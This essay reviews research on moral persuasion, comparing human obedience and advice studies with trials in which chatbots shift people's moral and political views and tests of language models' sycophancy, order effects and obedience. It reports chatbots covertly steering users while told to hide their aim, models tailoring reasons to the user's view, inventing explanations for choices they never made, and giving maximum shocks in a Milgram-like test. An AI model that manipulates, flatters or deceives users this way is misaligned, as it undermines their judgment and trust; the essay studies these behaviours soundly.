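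Knowledge is plausibly part of the explanation. A nurse who has given Valium many times can recognise an excessive dose at once and give the doctor a specific reason for objecting over the phone. A nurse holding a box of Astroten could check the doctor's order only against the label. Milgram's participants knew very little about electric shocks, and the experimenter had a prepared answer if they asked about injury.

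Other people probably helped too, though their effect depends on what they do. Milgram's participants usually refused when two fellow teachers did, but Burger's were no more likely to refuse after seeing one person refuse. Besides setting an example, a nurse's colleague can confirm that the dose is wrong or suggest calling the pharmacy.

Neither hospital study varied how much time nurses had, so comparing them gives little evidence about whether a longer pause alone would have helped. Time helped the nurses in the second study partly because they could use it to check the order. A nurse who can phone a pharmacist does not need unusual courage or skill in moral reasoning to refuse a dangerous order, whereas Milgram's participants could ask only the man who was telling them to continue.

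## Trials of moral advice and persuasion

An adviser has less power than Milgram's experimenter or the caller in the hospital studies, who gave orders, because people can ignore advice without defying anyone. Several recent trials have measured how much moral advice changes people's judgments. Most use chatbots, which can give hundreds of people the same advice or argue with each person individually.

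### Advice with and without reasons

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, report an online experiment from May 2023. They asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five others. Before answering, participants read a question such as "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?" and a reply ChatGPT had given in December 2022. At that time, ChatGPT recommended the sacrifice for some wordings of the question and opposed it for others.

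The researchers varied whether the reply was for or against the sacrifice and whether it contained several sentences of argument or only the recommendation. They also told some participants that the reply came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor. The table shows how many people then approved of pushing the stranger.

| Named source | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Swing (points) |
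|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |

Three of these swings are larger than the 47-point shift among philosophers when the disease problem mentioned deaths instead of lives saved. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, the advice always included an argument, and the swings were 55 points for a moral advisor and 38 for ChatGPT.

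The arguments made no significant difference. With only about 160 people in each of the eight groups, the study could have missed a modest effect, but not one that accounted for most of the shift. If participants had changed their minds because they weighed the arguments and were convinced, advice without arguments should have been much less influential.

Participants did notice the arguments. They rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they were no more likely to follow it. Those who followed advice also found it more plausible when they thought ChatGPT had written it than when they attributed the same text to a moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues interpret this as post-hoc rationalization. Participants rated ChatGPT's moral authority as low, so they could not use it to justify their answer and may have told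 themselves instead that the advice made sense. Alternatively, people may expect a computer to be logical.

Even a bare recommendation arguably conveyed some of the reasoning behind it. The question mentioned one life and five lives, so a reply in favour of the sacrifice hinted at the main argument for it. Following advice without hearing the reasons can also be sensible, as when a nurse trusts a doctor who knows more about a drug, but ChatGPT's answer depended on the question's wording and so carried almost no information about what was right. Participants could not discover this because they saw only one answer.

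The swings are probably somewhat larger than they would be across everyone who took part, because Krügel and colleagues counted only the 1,269 people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who skimmed the advice or forgot it were more likely to fail these checks, and it had probably influenced them less. Of those who passed, 681 had read advice to push and 588 had read advice not to. If the researchers assigned people evenly, more of the second group failed, so the two groups may no longer have been fully comparable.

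The experiment also lacked a control group that received no advice, so it cannot show how much each recommendation contributed. Without advice, most people oppose pushing the stranger, which suggests that the advice to push had the larger effect.

### Chatbots that argue from rules or consequences

The participants in that experiment read a single short reply. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead let people discuss moral dilemmas with a chatbot, then tested them again two weeks later. They built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules, such as the rule against killing, and one that argued from consequences.

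In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

The researchers measured the two kinds of moral thinking with process dissociation, an older and simpler method than the CNI model. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better outcome overall, so rules and consequences conflict. In the other ten, the harmful act achieves too little to be worth it, so rules and consequences both count against it. The method assumes that a person judges by consequences with probability *U*. When they don't, they reject the harmful act on principle with probability *D*. The two rates of rejection are then:

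- *U* + (1 − *U*)*D* when rules and consequences agree
- (1 − *U*)*D* when they conflict

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives *U*, and dividing the second rate by 1 − *U* gives *D*. For example, someone who rejects the harmful act in nine of the ten dilemmas where rules and consequences agree, and in four of the ten where they conflict, has a *U* of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a *D* of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. *D* cannot be calculated for someone who always follows consequences, because *U* is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one participant for this reason.

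Each chatbot moved people towards the style of moral reasoning it used. Discussing the dilemmas with the rule-based chatbot raised people's scores for rules by about one standard deviation, and roughly 70% of the increase remained two weeks later. The other chatbot raised scores for consequences by a similar amount, and about 80% of that increase remained. Neither chatbot significantly changed the other score.

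The study had no comparison group that didn't talk to a chatbot, but the passage of time cannot explain why its two groups moved in different directions. It is less certain that participants' moral outlook changed in a lasting way. They judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their previous answers and repeated them. In these dilemmas, rejecting a harmful act always meant doing nothing, so the method cannot distinguish respect for rules from a general reluctance to act.

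In a second study, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or alone, then rated 11 possible local government policies that the chatbots had not discussed. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot raised people's scores for rules, which in turn lowered their agreement with ten of the policies by 0.22 to 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. The ten included abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a near-total ban on private guns and the torture of terrorists, so people had not simply moved to the left or right. The researchers suggest that people became warier of supporting any change that might break a moral rule. They found no such effect for the chatbot that argued from consequences.

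These estimates combine the chatbot's effect on people's scores with the link between those scores and views on policy. Random assignment supports only the first part. For example, religious people might score higher for rules and also oppose abortion rights, without their scores affecting their views on abortion. The evidence that the chatbot changed views on policy is therefore weaker than the evidence that it changed judgments of the dilemmas.

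### Whether following an argument is being manipulated

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) counts influence as persuasion if people can inspect and reject the reasons they hear. By this standard, Lyu and colleagues' chatbots persuaded people. Participants could question what they read and made each final judgment themselves. Rules and consequences are also both relevant to whether an act is right. Someone who had never thought carefully about why rules against killing matter and changed their mind after hearing a good explanation would meet the second half of the definition of robustness.

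However, chance determined which chatbot people talked to, and therefore which reasons they heard. Many would presumably have shifted the other way if they had been assigned the other chatbot. Like the sister whose brother shows her only the record of falls, they could not consider reasons they weren't given. On Breakey's account, it also matters whether they expected a one-sided case, and people probably don't expect one from a chatbot they have asked for advice.

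Researchers could learn more by having everyone talk to both chatbots in random order. If people ended up with similar views in either order, the problem in the original trial would have been missing information, which hearing both sides would fix. If the order changed people's views, they would be failing to weigh the reasons even when they had them all.

### When the first answer sets the direction

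A trial in Hong Kong gave a chatbot instructions that come closer to manipulation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, participants talked with the chatbot for five minutes, then rated the act again. Four of the conversations were about the act, and the other four were controls about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

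The chatbot tried to make people more lenient if they had rated an act above 5, and stricter if they had rated it below 5. It was instructed to encourage leniency by emphasising mitigating factors, such as the pressure on the person who acted, and strictness by emphasising aggravating factors, such as irreversible harm. It was also instructed never to reveal which way it was steering.

When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, then to 7.0. The average for the control acts stayed at about 5.4.

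Some of this change would probably have happened without the chatbot, because of regression to the mean. Suppose a woman would usually rate the manager's behaviour at about 6, but is in a bad mood and gives it an 8. When asked again, she will probably give a number closer to 6. Very high ratings therefore tend to fall and very low ones tend to rise. The chatbot pushed ratings in those same directions, so it could have appeared to work even if it had no influence. The stable average for the control acts doesn't rule this out, because high ratings that fell and low ratings that rose would have cancelled out.

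Teng and colleagues address the problem in a supplement, where they compare high ratings with high control ratings and low with low. Immediately after the conversations, people had changed their ratings of the acts they discussed but not of the control acts. The difference was clear for low ratings (p = 0.008) and only just significant for high ones (p = 0.045). This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect.

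The evidence that the effect lasted is much weaker. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings also fell, although no chatbot had discussed those acts, while the high ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed, though Teng and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of lasting persuasion. They do not compare the groups' total change from the first rating to the last, which would show whether any gap remained. For low ratings, the change over the two weeks did not differ significantly between the groups.

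Choosing the direction at random for every act would have avoided the problem. A neutral chatbot that discussed the same acts would also have helped, because five minutes of talking about a wrong might change someone's rating whatever the chatbot says. Participants rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers conclude from this that they did not notice the influence. But people can like someone who is obviously trying to persuade them, so asking participants what they thought the chatbot was doing would have been a better test.

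### Counterarguments for younger and older adults

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), researchers in Japan, also presented people with arguments against their initial answers. The participants, 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83, used a six-point scale to judge two trolley problems, one about flipping a switch and one about pushing a man off a footbridge. An experimenter then reminded them of each answer and showed them a video of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite view. Participants read the argument aloud and judged the problem again.

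About a third of participants reversed their judgment (32% in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case). Older people did so more often than students (39% vs. 23% in the switch case and 41% vs. 32% in the footbridge case), but the difference was not statistically significant. In the footbridge case, older people who reversed their judgment scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who did not. General trust in AI had no detectable effect on reversals in either case.

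People who had found a judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it. That could be reasonable, since an argument should matter more to someone who is unsure. But unsure people are also more likely to answer differently the second time even without a new argument, and someone who has marked 3 or 4 on a six-point scale has to move only one point to reverse their judgment. No group judged the cases twice without reading a counterargument, so we don't know how many people would have switched anyway. Some participants may also have felt that the experimenter expected them to change their answer.

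Tamura and colleagues suggest that people check an argument for obvious errors and accept it if it seems good enough, an idea they take from research by Landes and colleagues. This would be a limited kind of deliberation. People would reject a ridiculous argument but not a polished, one-sided one.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Unlike these trials, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled humans, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a proposed British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

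The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved the average rating, measured as the difference from the control group's average rather than as a swing.

| Persuader | Effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
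| AI systems (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them. Still, none of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

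Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI systems' advantage to speed and quantity. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI systems reply at human speed and length, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI systems did no better than the coached debaters.

The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, though some people may have changed their minds because they learned more. Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, too short to check 37 claims. A long list of claims may persuade people just by making the case look strong, and the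 researchers say they cannot separate this from the effect of the content with their data.

The fourth experiment is the closest to a moral decision. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI system or a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The bonus was small, however, and people might be harder to persuade to give away a sum that mattered to them.

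When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months. In an earlier study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month.

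Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that talking with an AI system was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message from it, but Argyle (2025) found little advantage for interactive or personalised messages over a single generic one.

People may also defend their views less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant debated an AI system on a question such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some believed they were debating a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change a chatbot's opinion. If Mercier and Sperber are right that people reason best when they argue with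 each other, people who don't bother to challenge a chatbot lose much of that benefit.

### Facts and false beliefs

If people follow arguments because the arguments are good, true conclusions should be easier to argue for than false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that was allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory.

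The AI systems could substantially raise or lower belief in conspiracies, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more effective. People who heard the case for a conspiracy ended up trusting AI more than those who heard the case against it. Participants did show some signs of better judgment. Very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the conspiracy, and a later correction reversed the effect of arguments for it. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

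AI systems seem to talk people out of conspiracy theories in large part by presenting facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of these conversations, and of the changes it tested, only removing the facts clearly weakened the effect. Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. A version with about a third fewer claims worked as well as the original, so the number of claims may matter less than Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest, at least when a conversation already includes enough of them.

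In both studies, people seem to have responded to the evidence they were given, but they could not tell whether it was true. Looking it up might have helped them more than thinking harder. A brief lesson before the conversation may also offer some protection, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

### Why mass persuasion often fails

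Mercier has argued that people are not gullible and that attempts at mass persuasion, such as propaganda and election campaigns, mostly fail because people are vigilant about what others tell them. Costello and colleagues acknowledge his view and note that people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, which may help explain why mass persuasion is difficult.

The best test of covert persuasion by a chatbot supports Mercier's general conclusion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

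Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21. Like Teng and colleagues' chatbot, these chatbots argued against people's existing views. Regression to the mean cannot explain the results, however, because it would have affected the group that used the ordinary chatbot just as much.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that people must receive a message before they can accept it. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and people may rarely have mentioned it. If so, its failure shows that it had few chances to persuade anyone, not that people heard its arguments and rejected them. When people did sit through an argument, many accepted it.

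Other trials suggest the same explanation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that AI systems were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost describes a trial during an American election in which a conversation of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, considerably more than advertisements usually do. But campaigns cannot make voters talk to a chatbot for six minutes, let alone 14. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the large effects in these studies have carried over to the real world.

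Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into such conversations. This is fair for voters who would rather talk about something else, but less reassuring for moral advice, because people who want advice start the conversation themselves. If the sister asks a chatbot whether her father should move into a home, she has already given it her attention, and she may have told it only what her brother told her.

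## Human deliberation as a benchmark for AI systems

If the sister does ask a chatbot about her father, its advice may depend on whether she mentions his falls first or last, or on what she says she wants to do. Researchers now test language models for such weaknesses with experiments much like those on people. Millière claims that people are far more resilient than models, which suggests a natural standard that a system should be at least as hard to manipulate as a person. Developers could use this standard only if they knew how hard people are to manipulate and could measure models in a comparable way.

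### Rearranging a moral conversation

Tennant and colleagues built simulated conversations from 200 dilemmas. Half were everyday problems and half were riskier situations that an AI agent might face. Each dilemma came with one reason for an action and one against it, and reasonable people could disagree about the answer. A scripted user described the situation, gave both reasons and finally asked what to do. The researchers varied four things:

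- which of the two reasons came first
- whether the reasons came in one message or in two
- whether the user leaned towards the action, leaned against it or expressed no view
- whether the user later added nothing, some talk about the weather or a relevant new fact

The weather talk and the new facts also appeared in capital letters, as if the user were upset, but the capitals made no difference. There were 60 versions of each dilemma and 48,000 conversations across four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro). Gemini 3.1 Pro also rated each piece of advice from −1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it). On a sample of answers, it gave exactly the same rating as human raters 86% of the time, while two humans agreed 94% of the time.

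Relevant facts affected the models' advice, as they should, while talk about the weather had no effect. In one example, a model advises a guest to expose a resort's unethical practices, and the guest replies that there is no WiFi and they are leaving in two hours. In the everyday dilemmas, facts like these moved the advice by up to 0.66 points in the right direction. Claude's advice moved least. In the AI dilemmas, new reasons in favour of acting moved it by only 0.15 points, though Claude still responded to reasons against acting. This may be sensible caution about risky actions or a failure to respond to good reasons.

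When the two reasons came in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to whichever came last. Swapping the order reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and presenting the reasons in two messages instead of one reversed it in 10% to 24%. Models can answer the same question differently each time, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the conversations, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. But chance cannot explain why the models consistently favoured the later reason.

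The user's opinion had a smaller effect. The two Gemini models and GPT moved towards it by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. In single dilemmas the shift could reach 1.5 points. Claude did not move significantly.

A user's opinion can be relevant. If the sister says she thinks she should keep her father at home, she may be revealing that she is willing to look after him. But the scripted users said what they thought they should do without giving a reason, so their opinions gave a model little information.

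### Reasons that follow the user

Tennant and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can give in to a user. In moral verdict sycophancy, it changes its answer. In moral deliberative sycophancy, it also changes its reasons, so the user receives what looks like an independent argument for their existing view. A chatbot might emphasise the father's attachment to his house if the sister leans towards keeping him there, and his falls if she leans the other way. She would see only one of these answers and could easily find it thoughtful.

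An AI judge flagged passages that justified the user's preferred view. These passages were more common when the user had stated a view, especially in the next reply. Models whose advice shifted more also produced more of them.

This resembles post-hoc rationalization in people, except that the model's reasons support the user's conclusion rather than defending its own intuition, as Haidt's lawyer does. A closer human parallel is the people who shifted their stated view towards a partner's before a discussion had begun.

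The evidence does not establish that the models chose a verdict before producing reasons for it. A user's opinion may draw a model's attention to one side of a dilemma, leading it to produce more reasons for that side and then reach a verdict that fits them. The reasons and the verdict would both follow the user's opinion, but the reasons would have helped determine the verdict.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a cleaner case that resembles the choice blindness experiments. Two models played a game in which they were supposed to have secretly chosen one of ten possibilities. When the researchers selected a choice at random and added it to the conversation, the models later gave explanations that fitted it. When the researchers supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, the models reported that reason. So models can report a real reason if there is one,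 but can also produce a plausible one if there isn't. The same is true of the people in the park who defended answers they never gave.

### Good and bad endorsements

A model would be a bad adviser if it always yielded to users or never did. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models yield selectively. Nine models, including GPT-4o and several small open ones, answered 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions with two options each. The researchers then added a nudge saying that experts, or most people, favoured one option. They called a nudge helpful if it favoured the answer in the question's source benchmark, and misleading if it favoured the other option.

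| Questions and instructions | Corrected a wrong answer after a helpful nudge | Abandoned a right answer after a misleading nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| Moral, asked to reason briefly first | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| Moral, told to judge independently of other people's views | 17.2% | 16.3% |

On factual questions, the models followed helpful nudges more often than misleading ones, although three of the nine did the reverse. On moral questions, they followed both about equally often. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

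The result has a less worrying explanation. Before any nudge, the models gave the benchmark's answer to moral questions 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, nothing distinguishes a helpful nudge from a misleading one for that model, because both just contradict its answer. The experiment would then show that the models' moral judgments didn't match the benchmark's, not that the models ignore good reasons, which the nudges didn't contain anyway. Kim and Flanigan point out that the models often abandoned even confident moral answers after misleading nudges, so they weren't merely unsure. That doesn't explain why nine models scored at chance, which may be partly because of how the researchers reworded the questions.

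Their finding about reasoning is harder to dismiss. Asking the models to reason before answering moral questions made them follow both kinds of nudge more often. The researchers read 500 examples in which a model had reasoned and then followed a misleading nudge. In about 35% of the factual examples, but only 16% of the moral ones, the reasoning reached the right answer and the model then gave the wrong one. In most of the other moral examples, the nudge had already distorted the reasoning.

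Deliberating did not make these models safer, just as extra reflection did not protect philosophers against order effects. But their reasoning was brief, and most of the models were old. *Room to Reconsider*, by contrast, found that a model corrected itself more often when it had enough room to finish its reasoning.

Models also defer to experts more than to crowds. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions in five languages. When a model had answered correctly, it switched to a wrong answer 41.1% of the time if that answer was attributed to an expert, and 12.5% of the time if it was attributed to a majority. Ravikiran and Vohra acknowledge that not all such deference is irrational, but the models could not check that the expert existed.

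### Dilemmas given to people and to models

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. People are often biased towards inaction, and the models showed a stronger bias. The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. According to PsyPost, people did not show this bias. In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call while your roommate has a serious problem. A model may say no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help.

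This is some of the best support for Millière's comparison, since people resisted an irrelevant change of wording and models did not. But the four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are several generations old, and a preference for the word "no" is a peculiar weakness, so it is poor evidence of how they would respond to someone trying to deceive them.

Labels can affect models' moral choices as much as wording can. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, asked models whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. Changing the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' choices, often reversing them. Earlier research had used the same scenarios to argue that models share many human moral preferences, such as saving more lives. Oh and Demberg found that this research had distributed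 the options unevenly between the labels, so some apparent moral preferences may have been preferences for a label. In simpler cases without conflicting values, the models chose accurately regardless of format.

Identical questions can be a harder test for models than for people, or the reverse, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Changing an option's label from "1" to "A" seems unlikely to change a person's mind about who should die, but it might change a model's answer. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes a study that gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same questions and rating scales as human participants, and acknowledges that the format itself might bias the models.

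In 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, summarised by the news site Disabled World, machines complied far more readily than humans with openly unethical instructions. That is a reason to worry about delegating work to machines, but they complied without being manipulated.

### Milgram's experiment with language models

*Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models in the role of Milgram's teacher. Scripted software played the experimenter and the learner. The model could refuse or press 12 buttons in turn, each for a stronger shock, and the experimenter could prod it up to five times. Each model went through the experiment 30 times under each of eight conditions.

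In the paper's condition closest to Milgram's, models gave the final shock in 65 of 330 runs, or 20%, compared with 65% of the men in Milgram's first experiment. Three of the 11 models accounted for 63 of those runs, and six never gave the final shock. The paper's statement that most models reached or approached the last button before refusing is true of their most obedient runs.

These results do not show that the typical model is kinder than the typical resident of New Haven. Milgram's experiment is among the most famous in psychology, so the models' training data very probably included descriptions of it. Unlike Milgram's participants, the models also did not face a stern man in a technician's coat. The 20% figure is not typical of individual models, because LFM2-24B-A2B gave the final shock in 28 of its 30 runs and Kimi-K2.5 in none. Thirty runs of one model are also more like one person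 taking part thirty times than like thirty people.

### Why the figures cannot be lined up

The 22% of cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed its advice is not directly comparable to the 21-point swing in people's answers when they read trolley cases in a different order. Tennant and colleagues gave the model the same dilemma in both orders and counted every reversal, in either direction, whereas a swing shows only the minimum share of people who would have answered differently. They also reordered the reasons within a single dilemma, while the trolley study reordered two separate dilemmas.

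Better measurement would fix that problem, but others come from differences between people and software. Wording that misleads a model once will probably mislead it in every conversation. People vary much more, so a trick that works on one employee may fail on the next. Millions of people may also consult the same model, so even a low error rate can do a lot of harm. A human adviser who sees 200 people a year and gives bad advice to 5% of them misleads ten, while a chatbot that gives bad advice in 1% of a million conversations misleads 10,000.

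A manipulator can also try again. Suppose each attempt on a model has a 1% chance of success and the model has no memory of earlier attempts. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. A test that recorded the success rate of single attempts would make this model look very robust. A con man who tried the same employee 100 times would be reported to the police long before he finished, but organisations are still vulnerable to repetition because he can try 100 different employees instead.

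Defenders also have some advantages. The company that runs a model can watch for repeated attempts at manipulation, and it can correct a weakness in every copy at once. The hospital staff who received phishing training had to learn individually, and most of them learned very little.

Memory makes a difference even within one conversation. A human participant who has just told the experimenter that he is worried about the learner remembers saying so. In one of Pihlakas and Dagohoy's conditions, however, the software deleted the model's comments from the record and kept only its decisions, as some companies do to save money. DeepSeek-V3 never gave the final shock in the condition closest to Milgram's, but it did so in 18 of 30 runs when the software deleted its comments and nothing else changed.

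A model sometimes has a better record of its earlier choices than a person does. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapted the choice blindness procedure for people and for 15 models. After a model chose between two responses, the researchers told it that it had preferred the other one. The model could check this claim because its original choice was still in the conversation, whereas the people in the park had only their memory and a form that researchers had altered. A record can also make a model less likely to change its answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model stuck to an earlier answer when that answer was shown as its own, but not when the researchers said it came from another model.

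Finally, people outside laboratories can check what they are told. The employee can phone the man's manager, and the nurse can ask a colleague about the dose. Most experiments on people and most tests of models don't allow this, so comparing their results means comparing an isolated person with an isolated model, although neither needs to work in isolation.

### Searching for influences that work on people

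Comparisons can also be biased against models, because attackers search for whatever works on them. A fair comparison would require searching equally hard for people's weaknesses.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this for three simple games. In the first, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and saw a smiley face if their choice had earned a reward. The researchers wanted to steer them towards one square, the target:

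1. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using records of 484 people who had played the game normally.
2. They trained a second program, the adversary, against this simulated player. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay out. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game.
3. They let the adversary play against 157 new people.

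People chose the target square 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. The adversary tended to place rewards on the target when people were about to choose it, and on the other square when they weren't about to choose that one.

To be effective, the adversary had to be trained on human data. One trained against a standard learning algorithm instead got the simulated player to choose the target only 58% of the time. An experimenter who tested only that adversary would have greatly underestimated how easily the player could be steered.

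In the second game, people had to press a key for common shapes but not for rare ones. The adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 by choosing when the rare shapes appeared.

The third game had a moral element. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to a partner, who received triple that amount and decided how much to return. An adversary playing the partner, trained to make as much money as possible, returned a lot at first, then sharply less once people trusted it, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who returned random amounts. Another version, trained to equalize final earnings, narrowed the gap. The same method could therefore exploit people's willingness to cooperate or use it for a fair result.

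These results show that a program can find effective ways to influence people without anyone specifying which human biases to exploit. They don't show that an optimised influence can overcome moral deliberation, because the games gave people little to deliberate about and the money at stake was a few cents. In a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency that led the work, Dezfouli called the research theoretical.

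Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to moral dilemmas in *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror*. They collected yes-or-no answers to everyday dilemmas from 200 people and trained a small model to imitate each person. The models were crude, predicting about 63% of a person's choices. The researchers then took pairs of people and picked dilemmas on which their models disagreed.

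The pairs disagreed on 43% of these dilemmas, compared with 37% of dilemmas chosen by a model that knew nothing about them. When they did disagree, each person took the side the models had predicted 77% of the time, compared with 48%. Deng and colleagues describe this as manipulating human behaviour, but the experiment identified questions on which people already differed and changed nobody's mind. Identifying such questions could still help someone who wanted to divide a group. To measure how far an optimised influence can move moral judgments, researchers would have to search for the wordings, orders or arguments that change a given person's answer.

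### Which standard to use

If "as robust as a person" means as robust as the average person, the standard depends heavily on the situation tested. Obedience in Milgram's experiments ranged from 3% to 93% depending on the situation, so a developer could meet the standard by choosing a situation in which people do badly. Tests designed for people would also miss weaknesses that AI systems have and people do not, such as sensitivity to labels.

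A trained person working under good conditions is a better benchmark. The conditions seem to matter more than the training. Philosophers were no better than others at resisting order effects, and phishing courses barely helped, but 16 of 18 nurses refused to give an excessive dose when they knew the drug and could talk to colleagues. A hospital that wants software to handle medication orders could require it to refuse at least as many dangerous orders as such nurses do and carry out as many legitimate ones. It could also give the software what the nurses had, including reliable dosing information, someone to ask and the option not to act. Because this standard is specific to one job, it is harder to apply to a general chatbot that might advise on both medication and divorce.

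Millière wants AI systems to be harder to manipulate than people, and the scale at which companies use them is a good argument for this. It is also achievable for some influences, such as the order in which a dilemma is presented. A developer can run the dilemma in both orders and tell the user if the advice changes. People can't check themselves this way, because they have already considered the case when they see it the second time.

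*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another ability that people lack. Two models were given scenarios that mentioned someone's race and gender, and could then put the same question to a copy of themselves with those details removed, whereas a juror who has heard inadmissible evidence can only try to ignore it. The models overwhelmingly adopted the copy's answer, which brought their decisions closer to those of a model never given the details than any other method tested did.

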